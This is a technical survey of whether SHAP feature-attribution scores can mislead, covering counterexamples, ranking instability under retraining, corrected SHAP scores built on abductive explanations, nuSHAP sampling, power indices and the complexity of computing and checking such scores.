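Being informative is much weaker than meeting the strict or the ranking guarantee, as the AND of two inputs shows. Under uniform inputs, its scores at (0,1) are −3/8 for feature 1 and +1/8 for feature 2. Eight functions of two yes/no inputs output 0 at that point, and each has a different pair of scores. A reader who knows how the scores are computed can therefore use them and the prediction to identify the function and see that feature 2 is irrelevant at (0,1), but a reader who takes the +1/8 at face value will wrongly conclude that feature 2 matters there.

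With uniform yes/no inputs, a two-class classifier needs more than three features before even the better-informed reader can fail. Up to three, the prediction and the scores always determine which features are relevant. Two different functions of three features can have the same prediction at the instance and the same scores in only one way. If the values are coded so that the instance is (1,1,1), one function must output 1 at every point with a single 1 and 0 at every point with two 1s, the other must do the reverse, and they must agree at (0,0,0). Both functions treat the three features alike, so all three are relevant in both.

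With four features they no longer do. Consider two classifiers and the instance (1,1,1,1), where both output 0:

- The first outputs 1 only at (1,1,1,0), (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1).
- The second outputs 1 only at (1,1,1,0), (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,1).

Both classifiers have scores of 5/192 for features 1, 2 and 3 and −51/192 for feature 4. The abductive explanations are {1,4} and {2,4} for the first classifier, but {1,4} and {3,4} for the second, so feature 3 is irrelevant in the first and feature 2 is irrelevant in the second. Since the scores are identical, no rule based only on them can determine whether feature 2 or feature 3 is irrelevant. Adding features that both classifiers ignore extends the example to any larger number of features.

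For models with numerical outputs, two features are enough. Both models below output a probability, and the instance is (1,1).

| x₁ | x₂ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Under uniform inputs, feature 1 has a score of 0.1 and feature 2 a score of zero in both models. This explanation is ideal for model A, which uses only feature 1, but the worst possible for model B, because x₂ = 1 fixes the output at 0.6 and feature 1 is irrelevant (for any tolerance below 0.2). Someone who sees only these scores cannot tell which case applies.

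This happens throughout the class of real-valued functions of two yes/no features. Suppose that only feature 1 is relevant at (1,1), and that the function outputs y at (1,1), y + c at (0,1), and y + b at (0,0). Every such function has a counterpart with the same scores for which only feature 2 is relevant. The counterpart outputs y at (1,1) and (0,1), y − c at (1,0), and y + b + 2c at (0,0). A test of which feature decides the output therefore has the same limit as the test for rising and falling outputs.

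A safe family has to avoid such pairs, but it doesn't have to be small or simple in the usual sense. Parity functions can depend on any number of inputs, and a decision tree needs exponentially many leaves to compute one. The family of parity functions is safe because it leaves out the other functions with the same scores.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, then evaluating the model repeatedly to solve it. They find that this approach can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. In the one-feature example, comparing the output at 0.8 with the output at 0.85 is enough to distinguish all three models. The SHAP score cannot distinguish all three, even though it requires an average over the whole range.

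Recourse often requires more evaluations, because a person may be able to combine changes in many ways. Suppose an applicant could realistically make any of a large set of changes, and 5% of them would lead to acceptance. If we try 60 changes at random, the chance that none works is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Unlike a list of scores, a successful search also identifies a specific change that works.

Relevance is harder to establish by querying. A single input that keeps a set of features fixed but gets another class shows that the set does not force the prediction, while proving that it does may require checking every combination of the other features. If 50 yes/no features are free and only one combination changes the class, random queries will almost certainly miss it. Direct evaluation therefore replaces attribution well for questions about a few nearby inputs, or about changes that work reasonably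 often, but abductive explanations usually require access to the model's structure.

### Rankings that change with retraining

Bilodeau and colleagues hold the scores fixed and ask which models could have produced them. *The Attribution Impossibility* compares models that could result from training on similar data, and asks whether one ranking of the features can suit them all. Its scores measure a feature's importance across a dataset, typically as the average absolute SHAP score. Its three requirements for a ranking are as follows.

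- Faithful: if a feature has a higher score than another in a model, the ranking puts it higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model in the class.
- Complete: the ranking puts one of every two features above the other, with no ties.

The paper notes that "complete" here is unrelated to whether scores add up to the prediction, but it also summarises Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is a mistake, since SHAP has both.

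For the proof, suppose that features j and k are strongly correlated, and that one model scores j higher while another scores k higher. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is also stable, it must keep that order for the second model, and so it is not faithful to that model, which scores k higher.

The answer depends on whether two such models exist, and they generally do when two features j and k play symmetrical roles in the data. Swapping the two inputs of a model that relies more on j than on k gives a model that is equally accurate on average and relies more on k. Neural networks, boosted trees and random forests all allow this swap, and a training procedure that treats the features alike is equally likely to produce either version.

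The theorem has been checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step. The core result requires only that models with opposite orders exist. The work in Lean also exposed two contradictions among the assumptions the researchers originally used for their numerical estimates.

Those estimates concern how unequally a model treats two features with correlation ρ. In boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The feature that the first tree uses captures much of the information the two share, which leaves less for the other to explain. A simplified calculation gives the first feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the second. At ρ = 0.9 this is 5.26, but the measured ratio of how often the trees used each feature was only about 2 for one-split trees and 1.3 for trees of depth three. The formula therefore predicts the size of the effect poorly in ordinary models.

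Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, tends to keep one of the two features and drop the other, so the ratio of their scores is infinite. Random forests train their trees independently, and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. The ranking can still flip, because it then depends on a tiny difference between two nearly equal scores.

The main experiments used a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features. Two of them, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei, have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 boosted models, the flip rate for this pair was 48%, where 50% would mean the order was random. Of all 435 feature pairs, 37% had a flip rate above 10%. Part of this came from using different test data for each model, and the share fell to 23% when all the models used the same test data.

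Neural networks were less stable, with 87% of pairs above the 10% threshold. Their scores were approximations, so the researchers also explained a single network 20 times to see how much of the instability came from the approximation. Only 11% of those pairs exceeded the threshold, which suggests that most of the instability came from differences between the networks.

Correlation alone does not make a feature ranking unstable. In a dataset of real loans, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, but their rankings were stable because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. But in a simulated lending system with five correlated income features, the main reason given for rejection depended on which of 25 models was used for 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants.

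### Averaging over models

The proposed remedy, called DASH, is to train many models, average each feature's importance over them, and report a tie when the data do not support an order. The deployed model and its predictions stay the same. On synthetic data with correlations of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%.

Averaging needs a rule for calling ties. If two features are exactly symmetrical, the average difference between their scores shrinks as one adds models, but its sign remains random. *The Attribution Impossibility* uses a standard significance test, which calls a tie when the average difference is smaller in magnitude than 1.96 times its standard error.

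Many models may be needed when two features differ only slightly in importance. If Δ is the true difference in importance and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between models, a flip rate of 5% requires about 2.71σ²/Δ² models. For perimeter and area in the cancer data, this is about 120. The flip rate was still 30% when averaging over 25 models. It was zero at 50, but only 50 models had been trained, so this may just reflect averaging the same full set each time.

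An averaged ranking describes what models trained on these data tend to use. Someone rejected by one particular model may need to know what that model used, which an average over 24 other models can hide. The researchers accept this limit and suggest that when someone needs an explanation of a single model, that model's scores be reported with a warning.

### Different meanings of "mislead"

A family of classifiers that met the strict guarantee could still produce unstable explanations. Suppose that two features are always equal in the training data, and that training produces either the classifier x₁ or the classifier x₂. Interventional SHAP gives the whole score to the feature that the classifier uses and zero to the other. Each explanation is correct by the standard of relevance over the full feature space, but retraining can reverse the ranking. Stable scores can also mislead, as they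 do in the earlier counterexamples, which each involve a single fixed model.

Another standard is whether a feature is associated with the outcome in the data, regardless of how the model uses it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects to methods that give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model to use other features. Suppose the outcome is a signal, x₁ is the signal plus independent noise, and x₂ is the same noise. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. x₂ is independent of the outcome but gets a non-zero score at most inputs. By this standard the score is misleading, so even linear models fail. By the standard of relevance to the model's numerical output, the score should be non-zero because changing x₂ changes the output, so no score can satisfy both standards for this model.

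The negative results apply to large neural networks under every definition. These networks lack the strict guarantee, are rich enough for Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, and allow the swap that makes rankings change with retraining. A guarantee for them would require a verifiable restriction, such as a limit on curvature, and would cover only the question that restriction suits.

Boosted trees are more like networks than the result on shallow trees might suggest, because that result limits the depth of a single tree and a boosted model adds up hundreds of them. Even trees with one split each can together follow the rising, flat or falling curve in small steps while keeping the same average, so limiting the depth of each tree is not enough. A guarantee would also require a limit on the number of trees or the shape of their sum, and most boosted models in use have no limit strict enough to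 exclude all three curves.

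## Can the score be changed so that every classifier is safe?

One can change the SHAP score instead of restricting the classifier. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* attributes all known cases of misleading scores to the usual value function, the expected output, and looks for a replacement that makes the scores safe for every classifier.

### What a value function should satisfy

The paper proposes three main requirements.

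- Value independence: the scores depend only on which inputs get the same class as the instance. Renumbering the other classes, or merging some of them, changes nothing as long as none of them merges with the predicted class.
- Numerical neutrality: the scores make sense even if the classes are only names.
- Compliance with relevancy: a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant, which is the strict guarantee.

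The expected output fails all three. The two trees for honours students show the first failure: renumbering the other classes changed the deciding feature's score from 0 to 0.278.

Baseline Shapley values, which give unknown features fixed reference values, do no better. Suppose the class is 1 when x₁ = 1 and 2x₂ otherwise. At (1,1), with (0,0) as the baseline, the worths are 0 for the empty set, 1 for {1}, 2 for {2} and 1 for both. Feature 1 determines the class but scores 0, while the irrelevant feature 2 scores 1. The problem also occurs with only two classes. For the AND of two inputs at (0,1), with (1,0) as the baseline, the scores are −1/2 and +1/2, so the irrelevant feature ties in magnitude with the relevant one. If a feature has more than two values, the baseline method also ignores inputs where that feature takes a value other than its actual or baseline value, although the classes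 of those inputs can affect which features are relevant.

A more promising candidate is expected similarity. Among the inputs that match the instance on a set of features, the set's worth is the share that also have the instance's class. This is equivalent to replacing the classifier with one that outputs 1 for the predicted class and 0 for every other, the remedy that worked for the honours-student trees. Expected similarity satisfies the first two requirements and is easy to add to the SHAP tool. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* tests it on six small trees with more than two classes and 112 possible inputs in total. The ordinary tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one at 43 of these inputs, and the modified tool did so at none.

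Those six trees are weak evidence of safety, because expected similarity doesn't correct misrankings in classifiers that already have two classes. It gives the AND at (0,1) scores of +3/8 and −1/8, which are the old scores with their signs reversed. All 40,448 four-feature functions that misranked a feature under the old score still misrank one.

| Worth of a set of features | Value independence | Numerical neutrality | Strict guarantee |
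|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output (SHAP scores) | No | No | No |
| Output with the other features at a baseline | No | No | No |
| Expected similarity | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 if the set forces the prediction, 0 otherwise | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The corrected SHAP score

The last row of the table defines the corrected SHAP score. It meets the strict guarantee for every classifier, with any number of classes and any kind of feature. A feature is pivotal for a set of features if the set does not force the prediction on its own but does after adding the feature. The proof has three steps.

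1. A set that forces the prediction still forces it after another feature joins. A feature's contribution to a set is therefore 1 if the feature is pivotal for that set and 0 otherwise. Contributions are never negative, so they cannot cancel.
2. Suppose feature i belongs to an abductive explanation X. Without i, the rest of X does not force the prediction, because X is minimal. Feature i is therefore pivotal for the rest of X, and its score is positive.
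3. Suppose instead that feature i is pivotal for some set S. Start from S with i added, and drop features one at a time for as long as the remaining set still forces the prediction. The result is an abductive explanation. It must contain i, since otherwise it would lie inside S, and S would already force the prediction. A feature that is in no abductive explanation is therefore never pivotal, and its score is zero.

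The proof does not use the input probabilities, so the guarantee holds whatever they are. The guarantee also covers regression models once we fix a tolerance for the output, although changing the tolerance can change the scores.

A feature's corrected score is the chance that it settles the prediction when we fix the features one at a time in a random order. Exactly one feature settles the prediction in each order, so the scores add up to 1. For the AND of two inputs, the scores are as follows.

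| Instance | Prediction | SHAP scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | −1/8, −1/8 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| (0,1) | 0 | −3/8, +1/8 | 1, 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | +1/8, −3/8 | 0, 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | +3/8, +3/8 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Corrected scores can also distinguish between relevant features. The earlier example was x₁ OR the AND of 99 other features, with every input at 1. Feature 1 settles the prediction unless it is added last, so it scores 0.99, while each of the others scores about 0.0001.

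One could instead start from contrastive explanations and give a set a worth of 1 if changing only its features can change the class. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* proves that this gives the same scores. A feature is pivotal for a set under one definition of worth when it is pivotal for the set of all remaining features under the other, and the Shapley formula gives those two sets equal weight. Each score therefore measures a feature's part in both keeping the prediction and changing it.

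### What the correction loses

Corrected scores are never negative, so they do not show which way a feature pushes the output. They always add up to 1 (unless a regression model's tolerance is so wide that no feature matters), so they do not show how far the prediction is from the average either. They are also the same for the AND at (0,0), where either input alone is enough to make the output 0, and at (1,1), where both inputs are needed to make it 1.

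The missing sign can matter to the person affected. The lending rule from earlier accepts applicants with both income and savings, or with both a guarantor and collateral. For the rejected applicant who has only collateral, the corrected scores are 1/6 for income, 1/6 for savings, 2/3 for the guarantor and 0 for collateral. These scores correctly rank the features by their role in forcing the rejection. But the applicant needs only a guarantor to get the loan because the collateral is already in place, and someone who took the zero to mean that the collateral made no difference might sell it. The collateral's positive SHAP score of 21/192 is at least a hint of its value.

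The corrected score also assigns a value of 0 to any set of features that almost forces the prediction. Suppose a classifier has ten yes/no features and outputs 1 when x₁ = 1, except when exactly one of the other nine is 0. When all ten features are 1, the only abductive explanation is the full set, so each feature has a corrected score of 0.1. Yet fixing only feature 1 preserves the prediction on 503 of the 512 remaining inputs. SHAP scores under uniform inputs describe this classifier much better, with about 0.40 for feature 1 and 0.01 for each of the others.

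### Estimating corrected scores with nuSHAP

Exact corrected scores are NP-hard to compute even for some circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores are easy to compute. A fast method would reveal which features are relevant, which is already hard to decide for these circuits. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, therefore introduce nuSHAP, a program that estimates the scores by sampling. It draws random orders of the features, fixes the features one at a time in each order, and records which one settles the prediction. A feature's estimated score is the share of orders in which it settles the prediction.

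The user chooses a margin of error and how often the error may exceed it. The experiments used a margin of 0.0015 with a 1.5% chance of a larger error. For a feature with a score near 1/2, the usual normal approximation implies sampling about 660,000 random orders.

An irrelevant feature is never pivotal, so its estimate is exactly zero however few orders the program draws, and it can't outrank a relevant feature. Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that none of the issues found in SHAP scores can occur. This is slightly too strong, because a relevant feature can also get an estimate of zero if it is pivotal only in rare orders and the program draws none of them. This can happen to the 99 features that each score 0.0001. Sampling therefore preserves the ranking guarantee but only half of the strict one.

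Each step must also check whether a set of features forces the prediction. This is quick for some models. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev list decision trees and graphs, monotone classifiers, naive Bayes and nearest-neighbour classifiers among the models for which one can find an abductive explanation in polynomial time. For complex models the checks would take too long, so nuSHAP tests sets against a sample of inputs and their predictions. A set passes if every sampled input with a different prediction differs from the instance on at least one feature in the set. With n sampled inputs and m features, each test takes at most about n × m comparisons.

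The proof of the strict guarantee still works if we replace the feature space with the sample throughout, but "irrelevant" then means irrelevant within the sample. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and the sample contains only (1,1) and (0,0). At (1,1), either feature alone rules out (0,0), so each has a corrected score of 1/2, even though the model never uses feature 2 and that feature's SHAP score under independent inputs would be zero. Missing inputs can also hide a relevant feature. If the sample for the AND at (1,1) contains only (1,1) and (0,1), feature 2 scores zero although the prediction depends on it. The sample-based score is therefore safe for the model itself only if the sample represents the feature space well enough.

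### How different are the rankings?

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the SHAP tool on eleven datasets. They used 50 instances from each, except for MNIST, a set of handwritten-digit images, where they used 20. They recorded the inputs the SHAP tool sampled and gave nuSHAP the same ones. In their April 2026 review, Létoffé and colleagues report these results again and conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools.

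Marques-Silva and colleagues measured agreement by rank-biased overlap, counting only the top five features. This measure takes the share of features that two rankings have in common in their top one, top two and so on up to the top five, and adds up these shares with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. The weights add up to only 0.97, or 0.94 for iris, which has four features, so even identical rankings cannot score 1. The highest values in the experiments match these limits, though Marques-Silva and colleagues are surprised that none reached 1.

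The table also gives the expected overlap if one ranking were random, which is about 1.78 divided by the number of features, or 0.41 for iris.

| Dataset | Model | Features | Mean overlap, signed SHAP | Mean overlap, absolute SHAP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | Decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | Decision tree | 6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| corral | Logistic regression | 6 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
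| adult | Logistic regression | 14 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| connect_4 | Nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spectf | Nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spambase | Nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| coil2000 | Boosted trees | 85 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| clean1 | Boosted trees | 166 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| dna | Boosted trees | 180 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | Neural network | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

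"Essentially no correlation" fits MNIST and perhaps coil2000, but it is much too strong for iris, where the rankings nearly agree, and for mux6. The rankings agree better than chance on every dataset except MNIST.

The results for mux6 and corral are the most informative about the models themselves. Both datasets have six yes/no features, so there are only 64 possible inputs, and the samples contained nearly all of them. Gaps in the sample therefore cannot explain the disagreement. For MNIST, nuSHAP used about 2,900 images with 784 pixels each. A few pixels are probably enough to distinguish a digit from every sampled image with a different prediction, even if they are far from enough to determine the network's output. Ties may also lower the overlap, because corrected scores can be exactly zero for many features, and the order of those features within the top five is then arbitrary.

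### Other scores built on the same explanations

Corrected SHAP scores have alternatives that also start from abductive explanations. Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, connect these scores through voting theory. A set of features that forces the prediction is like a group of voters large enough to pass a motion, and a feature's importance is like a voter's power. Political scientists measure that power with formulas called power indices. The corrected SHAP score is the one that Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954.

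The Banzhaf index also averages a feature's contributions but gives every set equal weight, whereas the Shapley formula gives more weight to each very small or very large set. Both meet the strict guarantee, and so does any average that gives every set positive weight, by the same proof. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes two other indices that do not meet it. The leave-one-out value counts only what a feature adds when all the others are known. The Owen value is for features that belong together in groups, and it leaves out sets that contain only part of another group. Either can give zero to a relevant feature because it skips the sets for which that feature is pivotal.

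Other scores use only the list of abductive explanations.

- Formal feature attribution, from *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023), is the share of abductive explanations that contain the feature.
- Its weighted version divides each explanation's vote equally among its members, so that a feature gets less credit for being in a long explanation. This is the Deegan–Packel index from voting theory.
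- The responsibility index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the feature.

All three meet the strict guarantee because each is positive exactly when some explanation contains the feature. The next table compares all these scores for the rejected applicant who has only collateral.

| Score | Income | Savings | Guarantor | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.35 | +0.11 |
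| Corrected SHAP | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Formal feature attribution | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted version | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Owen, with income and guarantor as a group | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |

The responsibility index does not reflect that the guarantor is in both explanations. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) gives a similar loan example, in which age appears in two of three explanations but gets the same responsibility as all but one of the other features. Formal feature attribution has a different limitation. In the example of x₁ OR the AND of 99 features, it scores all 100 features 1/2, because each belongs to one of the two explanations. Naudot and colleagues describe choosing an index for a given task as an understudied problem.

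Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, try to make the worth of a set less all-or-nothing. They note that two sets may both fail to force the prediction while one rules out far more adversarial examples than the other. In their AxFi scores, the worth of a set depends on how many minimal adversarial examples it rules out. Let n be the number of contrastive explanations, and let wᵢ be the number of adversarial examples that change exactly the features in the contrastive explanation Yᵢ. The Shapley version of the score for feature j is then

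(1/n) × Σ wᵢ / |Yᵢ|, summed over the contrastive explanations that contain j.

The score splits each contrastive explanation's weight equally among its members because each is equally likely to be fixed first, and the first one fixed rules out all of the explanation's examples. The Banzhaf version divides by 2^(|Yᵢ|−1) instead of |Yᵢ|. Both versions meet the strict guarantee and are fast to compute for decision trees, which have relatively few contrastive explanations. A tree can have exponentially many abductive explanations, so scores that need the full list of them are impractical.

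AxFi scores can reverse the order of relevant features. Suppose x₂ has six possible values, x₁ and x₃ have two each, and the class is 1 when x₁ = 1 and either x₂ = 5 or x₃ = 1. At (1,5,1), the abductive explanations are {1,2} and {1,3}, and the corrected scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The contrastive explanation {1} covers one adversarial example, while {2,3} covers five. The AxFi scores are therefore 1/2, 5/4 and 5/4, which puts feature 1 last. Huang and colleagues' program weights each contrastive explanation by the share of inputs that are adversarial instead of their number, which puts feature 1 first again. AxFi scores also don't help with the ten-feature classifier that almost always follows x₁. Changing any one feature there changes the class, so all ten features still score the same.

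### Is the guarantee built into the definition?

Corrected SHAP scores agree with relevance only because their value function already contains it. The guarantee holds for every classifier because it does not depend on the properties of any particular one. It therefore cannot show that relevance is the right standard, which needs a separate argument.

The same is true of SHAP scores, which add up to the difference from the average output because their value function is an average. Any choice of game has to be justified by the question the reader wants to answer. A reader who asks which features force a decision has good reason to prefer the corrected score, but that score doesn't show how much each feature contributes to a predicted price being above average.

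The strict guarantee also constrains a score only slightly. A score would meet it by giving 0 to every irrelevant feature and either 1 or a random positive number to each relevant one. The guarantee is therefore no reason to prefer one ranking of the relevant features over another, and the rival scores differ in how they rank those features.

For this reason, a low overlap with nuSHAP does not show that the SHAP tool is wrong. Huang and colleagues compared AxFi, weighted formal feature attribution and the absolute scores of the SHAP tool on ten datasets. On data about vehicle types, AxFi and weighted formal feature attribution had a mean overlap of only 0.18, although both use formal explanations. The overlap with the SHAP tool was 0.36 for AxFi and 0.30 for weighted formal feature attribution. If low overlap were evidence of error, as the nuSHAP comparison assumes, AxFi would be stronger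 evidence against weighted formal feature attribution than against the SHAP tool, and vice versa. Counting how often an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, as Huang and Marques-Silva did for the meningitis tree, is a better test because it does not depend on how another score ranks the relevant features.

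## Would a guarantee about scores protect the people who read them?

Even if the theorem is sound, a guarantee about exact scores helps a decision-maker only if the software computes those scores accurately enough and the decision-maker draws the right conclusion from them.

### Which exact scores are feasible to compute?

SHAP scores add up to the prediction minus the classifier's average output. The average can therefore be worked out from all the scores for one instance, so the scores are at least as hard to compute as the average. *Beyond Shapley* cites a result by Van den Broeck and colleagues that the scores are also no harder to compute when the inputs are independent. If the average takes polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, so do the scores.

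Decision trees show how this is possible even though the Shapley formula sums over exponentially many sets of features. Each leaf that predicts class 1 is reached by a path of tests, with any repeated tests of a feature merged into one. Let pⱼ be the chance that an unknown feature j passes its test, and let cⱼ be 1 if the instance passes that test and 0 if it fails. The chance of reaching the leaf is a product with one factor per test, cⱼ for each known feature and pⱼ for each unknown one. Shapley weights depend only on how many features are known, so we only need the sum of these products for each number k of known features. That sum is the coefficient of tᵏ in the product of (pⱼ + cⱼt) over the other features on the path. Feature i's score for the leaf is (cᵢ − pᵢ) times the weighted sum of these coefficients, and by additivity its score for the tree is the sum over all such leaves.

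For the AND of two inputs at (0,1), only one leaf predicts class 1, and its tests are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. The score for feature 1 is (0 − ½)(½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = −3/8, the same as before.

Huang and Marques-Silva relied on an algorithm by Arenas and colleagues that covers a wider class, deterministic and decomposable Boolean circuits. In these circuits, the inputs to an AND gate depend on separate features, so their probabilities multiply. No two inputs to an OR gate can be true together, so their probabilities add. One pass through the circuit therefore gives the average output.

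Additivity also makes Shapley values easy to compute for the numerical output of a sum of trees, but it doesn't help when the trees vote on a class. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows which cases are easy and which are hard. In the table, "fast" means polynomial time, and the dependent inputs come from a hidden Markov model, in which unobserved states link the features.

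| Model and output | Independent inputs | Dependent inputs, interventional scores | Dependent inputs, observational scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Fast | Fast | #P-hard |
| Linear model, numerical output | Fast | Fast | #P-hard |
| Sum of trees, numerical output | Fast | Fast | #P-hard |
| Vote of trees, class label | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Neural network | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

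The third and fourth rows show that sums of trees have the same gap as additive models. Owners of boosted trees can get exact scores for the total, but usually not for the decision based on it. Bassan and colleagues compared six kinds of explanation for additive models, and SHAP was the only one whose difficulty depended on whether the output being explained was a number or a class.

Observational scores can be hard to compute even for models that use a single feature. The problem is already #P-hard for such models if the features follow a naive Bayes distribution, in which one feature influences all the others. *Beyond Shapley* avoids this with asymmetric Shapley values, which count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. Under naive Bayes inputs, these take polynomial time for exactly the model families whose ordinary scores take polynomial time with independent inputs.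 But they are different scores, so a guarantee proved for ordinary SHAP scores would need a new proof to cover them. Other ways of averaging contributions have similar limits. *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) shows that the link between scores and average outputs is not unique to SHAP, although some indices may be easier to compute than the averages.

Hardness results describe how computation grows with the size of the model, so they don't rule out exact scores for small models. Huang and Marques-Silva consider it realistic to tabulate a classifier with 30 to 40 yes/no features, and that table is enough to compute every score.

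For larger models, a guarantee can hold for scores that nobody can feasibly compute. Monotone classifiers, for example, meet the strict condition at the instance where every input is 1. But when a monotone rule is an AND of many ORs, computing its average output is #P-hard, and so is computing the scores. The guarantee adds little here, because the relevant features at this instance are the ones left in the rule after its redundant ORs are removed.

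### How hard is it to check a guarantee?

Testing a guarantee on a given model also requires knowing which features are relevant. A feature is relevant if some set of features that includes it forces the prediction but no longer does so when that feature is removed. Showing relevance requires searching for such a set, and confirming that the set forces the prediction can require checking every input with the same values for those features. In general, deciding relevance is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that combine a search with this kind of check. It is NP-complete for deterministic decomposable circuits and takes polynomial time for decision trees.

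For these circuits, relevance is easier to prove than irrelevance. A single abductive explanation proves that every feature in it is relevant, whereas proving a feature irrelevant requires ruling out every explanation that might contain it. Every breach of the ranking guarantee involves an irrelevant feature, so even confirming a suspected breach can be hard.

Under the strict guarantee, one could decide whether a feature is relevant by computing its SHAP score and checking whether it is zero. So if a family's exact SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time but deciding relevance is NP-hard, the family cannot have the strict guarantee unless P = NP.

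The ranking guarantee would also help, though less. For these circuits, an auditor can quickly find an abductive explanation by going through the features one at a time and dropping each one if the average output with the remaining features fixed still equals the prediction. Under the ranking guarantee, every feature with a larger absolute score than at least one member of that explanation must also be relevant. The auditor could then confirm that the features at the top of the list are relevant without solving the hard problem, although other relevant features might be further down.

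### How far was the SHAP tool from the exact scores?

Huang and Marques-Silva measured the tool's error on the six benchmark trees described earlier. To compare the tool fairly with the exact algorithm, they gave it uniform samples of each tree's inputs as its data. They then counted wrong pairs, meaning pairs of features that the tool ordered differently from the exact scores.

The tool's full ranking matched the exact one at only 113 of 3,200 inputs (3.5%), all from two of the six datasets. It had more than four wrong pairs at about 71% of the inputs and more than eight at about 30%.

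By these figures, the tool rarely gets the whole order right, but its rankings are far from random. Nine features form 36 pairs and ten features form 45, so a random order would get about 18 or 22 of them wrong. The tool got more than 16 wrong at only eight inputs. The count treats all pairs alike, even those with nearly equal scores or two relevant features, so it doesn't measure how often the tool's error puts an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

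Those trees had at most ten features. Systems that must explain thousands of decisions a day often take further shortcuts. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) studied explanations for fraud detection, where the system has only milliseconds to respond. They trained neural networks to predict Shapley values instead of estimating them for each case, then compared the predictions with careful estimates. The top feature was the same in both about 82% of the time when unknown features were drawn independently from the data, but only 63% of the time for observational scores. So even if a theorem guaranteed that the feature with the top exact score was relevant, in many cases the analyst would see a different one.

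### How sampling can reverse a correct order

A simple way to estimate SHAP scores is to draw random orders of the features and average each feature's contribution over them. In the earlier example of the AND of three inputs at (0,0,1), with uniform inputs, the exact scores rank the features correctly. Relevant features 1 and 2 each get −1/12, and irrelevant feature 3 gets +1/24. A single order gives one of the following results.

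| Order in which features become known | Chance | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 first | 1/3 | −1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 first | 1/3 | 0 | −1/8 | 0 |
| 3 first, then 1 | 1/6 | −1/4 | 0 | +1/8 |
| 3 first, then 2 | 1/6 | 0 | −1/4 | +1/8 |

Suppose the program draws two orders, one starting with feature 2 and one starting with feature 3 and then feature 2. The estimates are 0 for feature 1, −3/16 for feature 2 and +1/16 for feature 3. Feature 3 is irrelevant but ranks above feature 1, even though exact Shapley values provably never misrank a feature for conjunctions with these input probabilities. The chance of such a mistake is 28% with two orders, 11% with ten, and less than one in a thousand with 100.

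A hundred orders are enough here because the gap between the exact scores is large. The typical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders, so detecting a gap half as wide takes about four times as many. The program usually also has to estimate the expected outputs, which adds error.

Sampling can also break the strict guarantee. In a parity function with uniform inputs, only the last input revealed in each sampled order contributes anything. With ten inputs, it takes about 29 orders on average before every relevant input has a non-zero estimate. The program nuSHAP can miss relevant features in the same way.

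### Has anyone tested the readers?

Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that Shapley values "should be expected to mislead decision makers", and *Explainability is Not a Game* warns that these values can lead people into error. Both papers infer this from the scores for particular classifiers, including the imaginary college's, and neither studied human participants. The inference is reasonable if people treat the largest bar on a chart as the main reason for a decision, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

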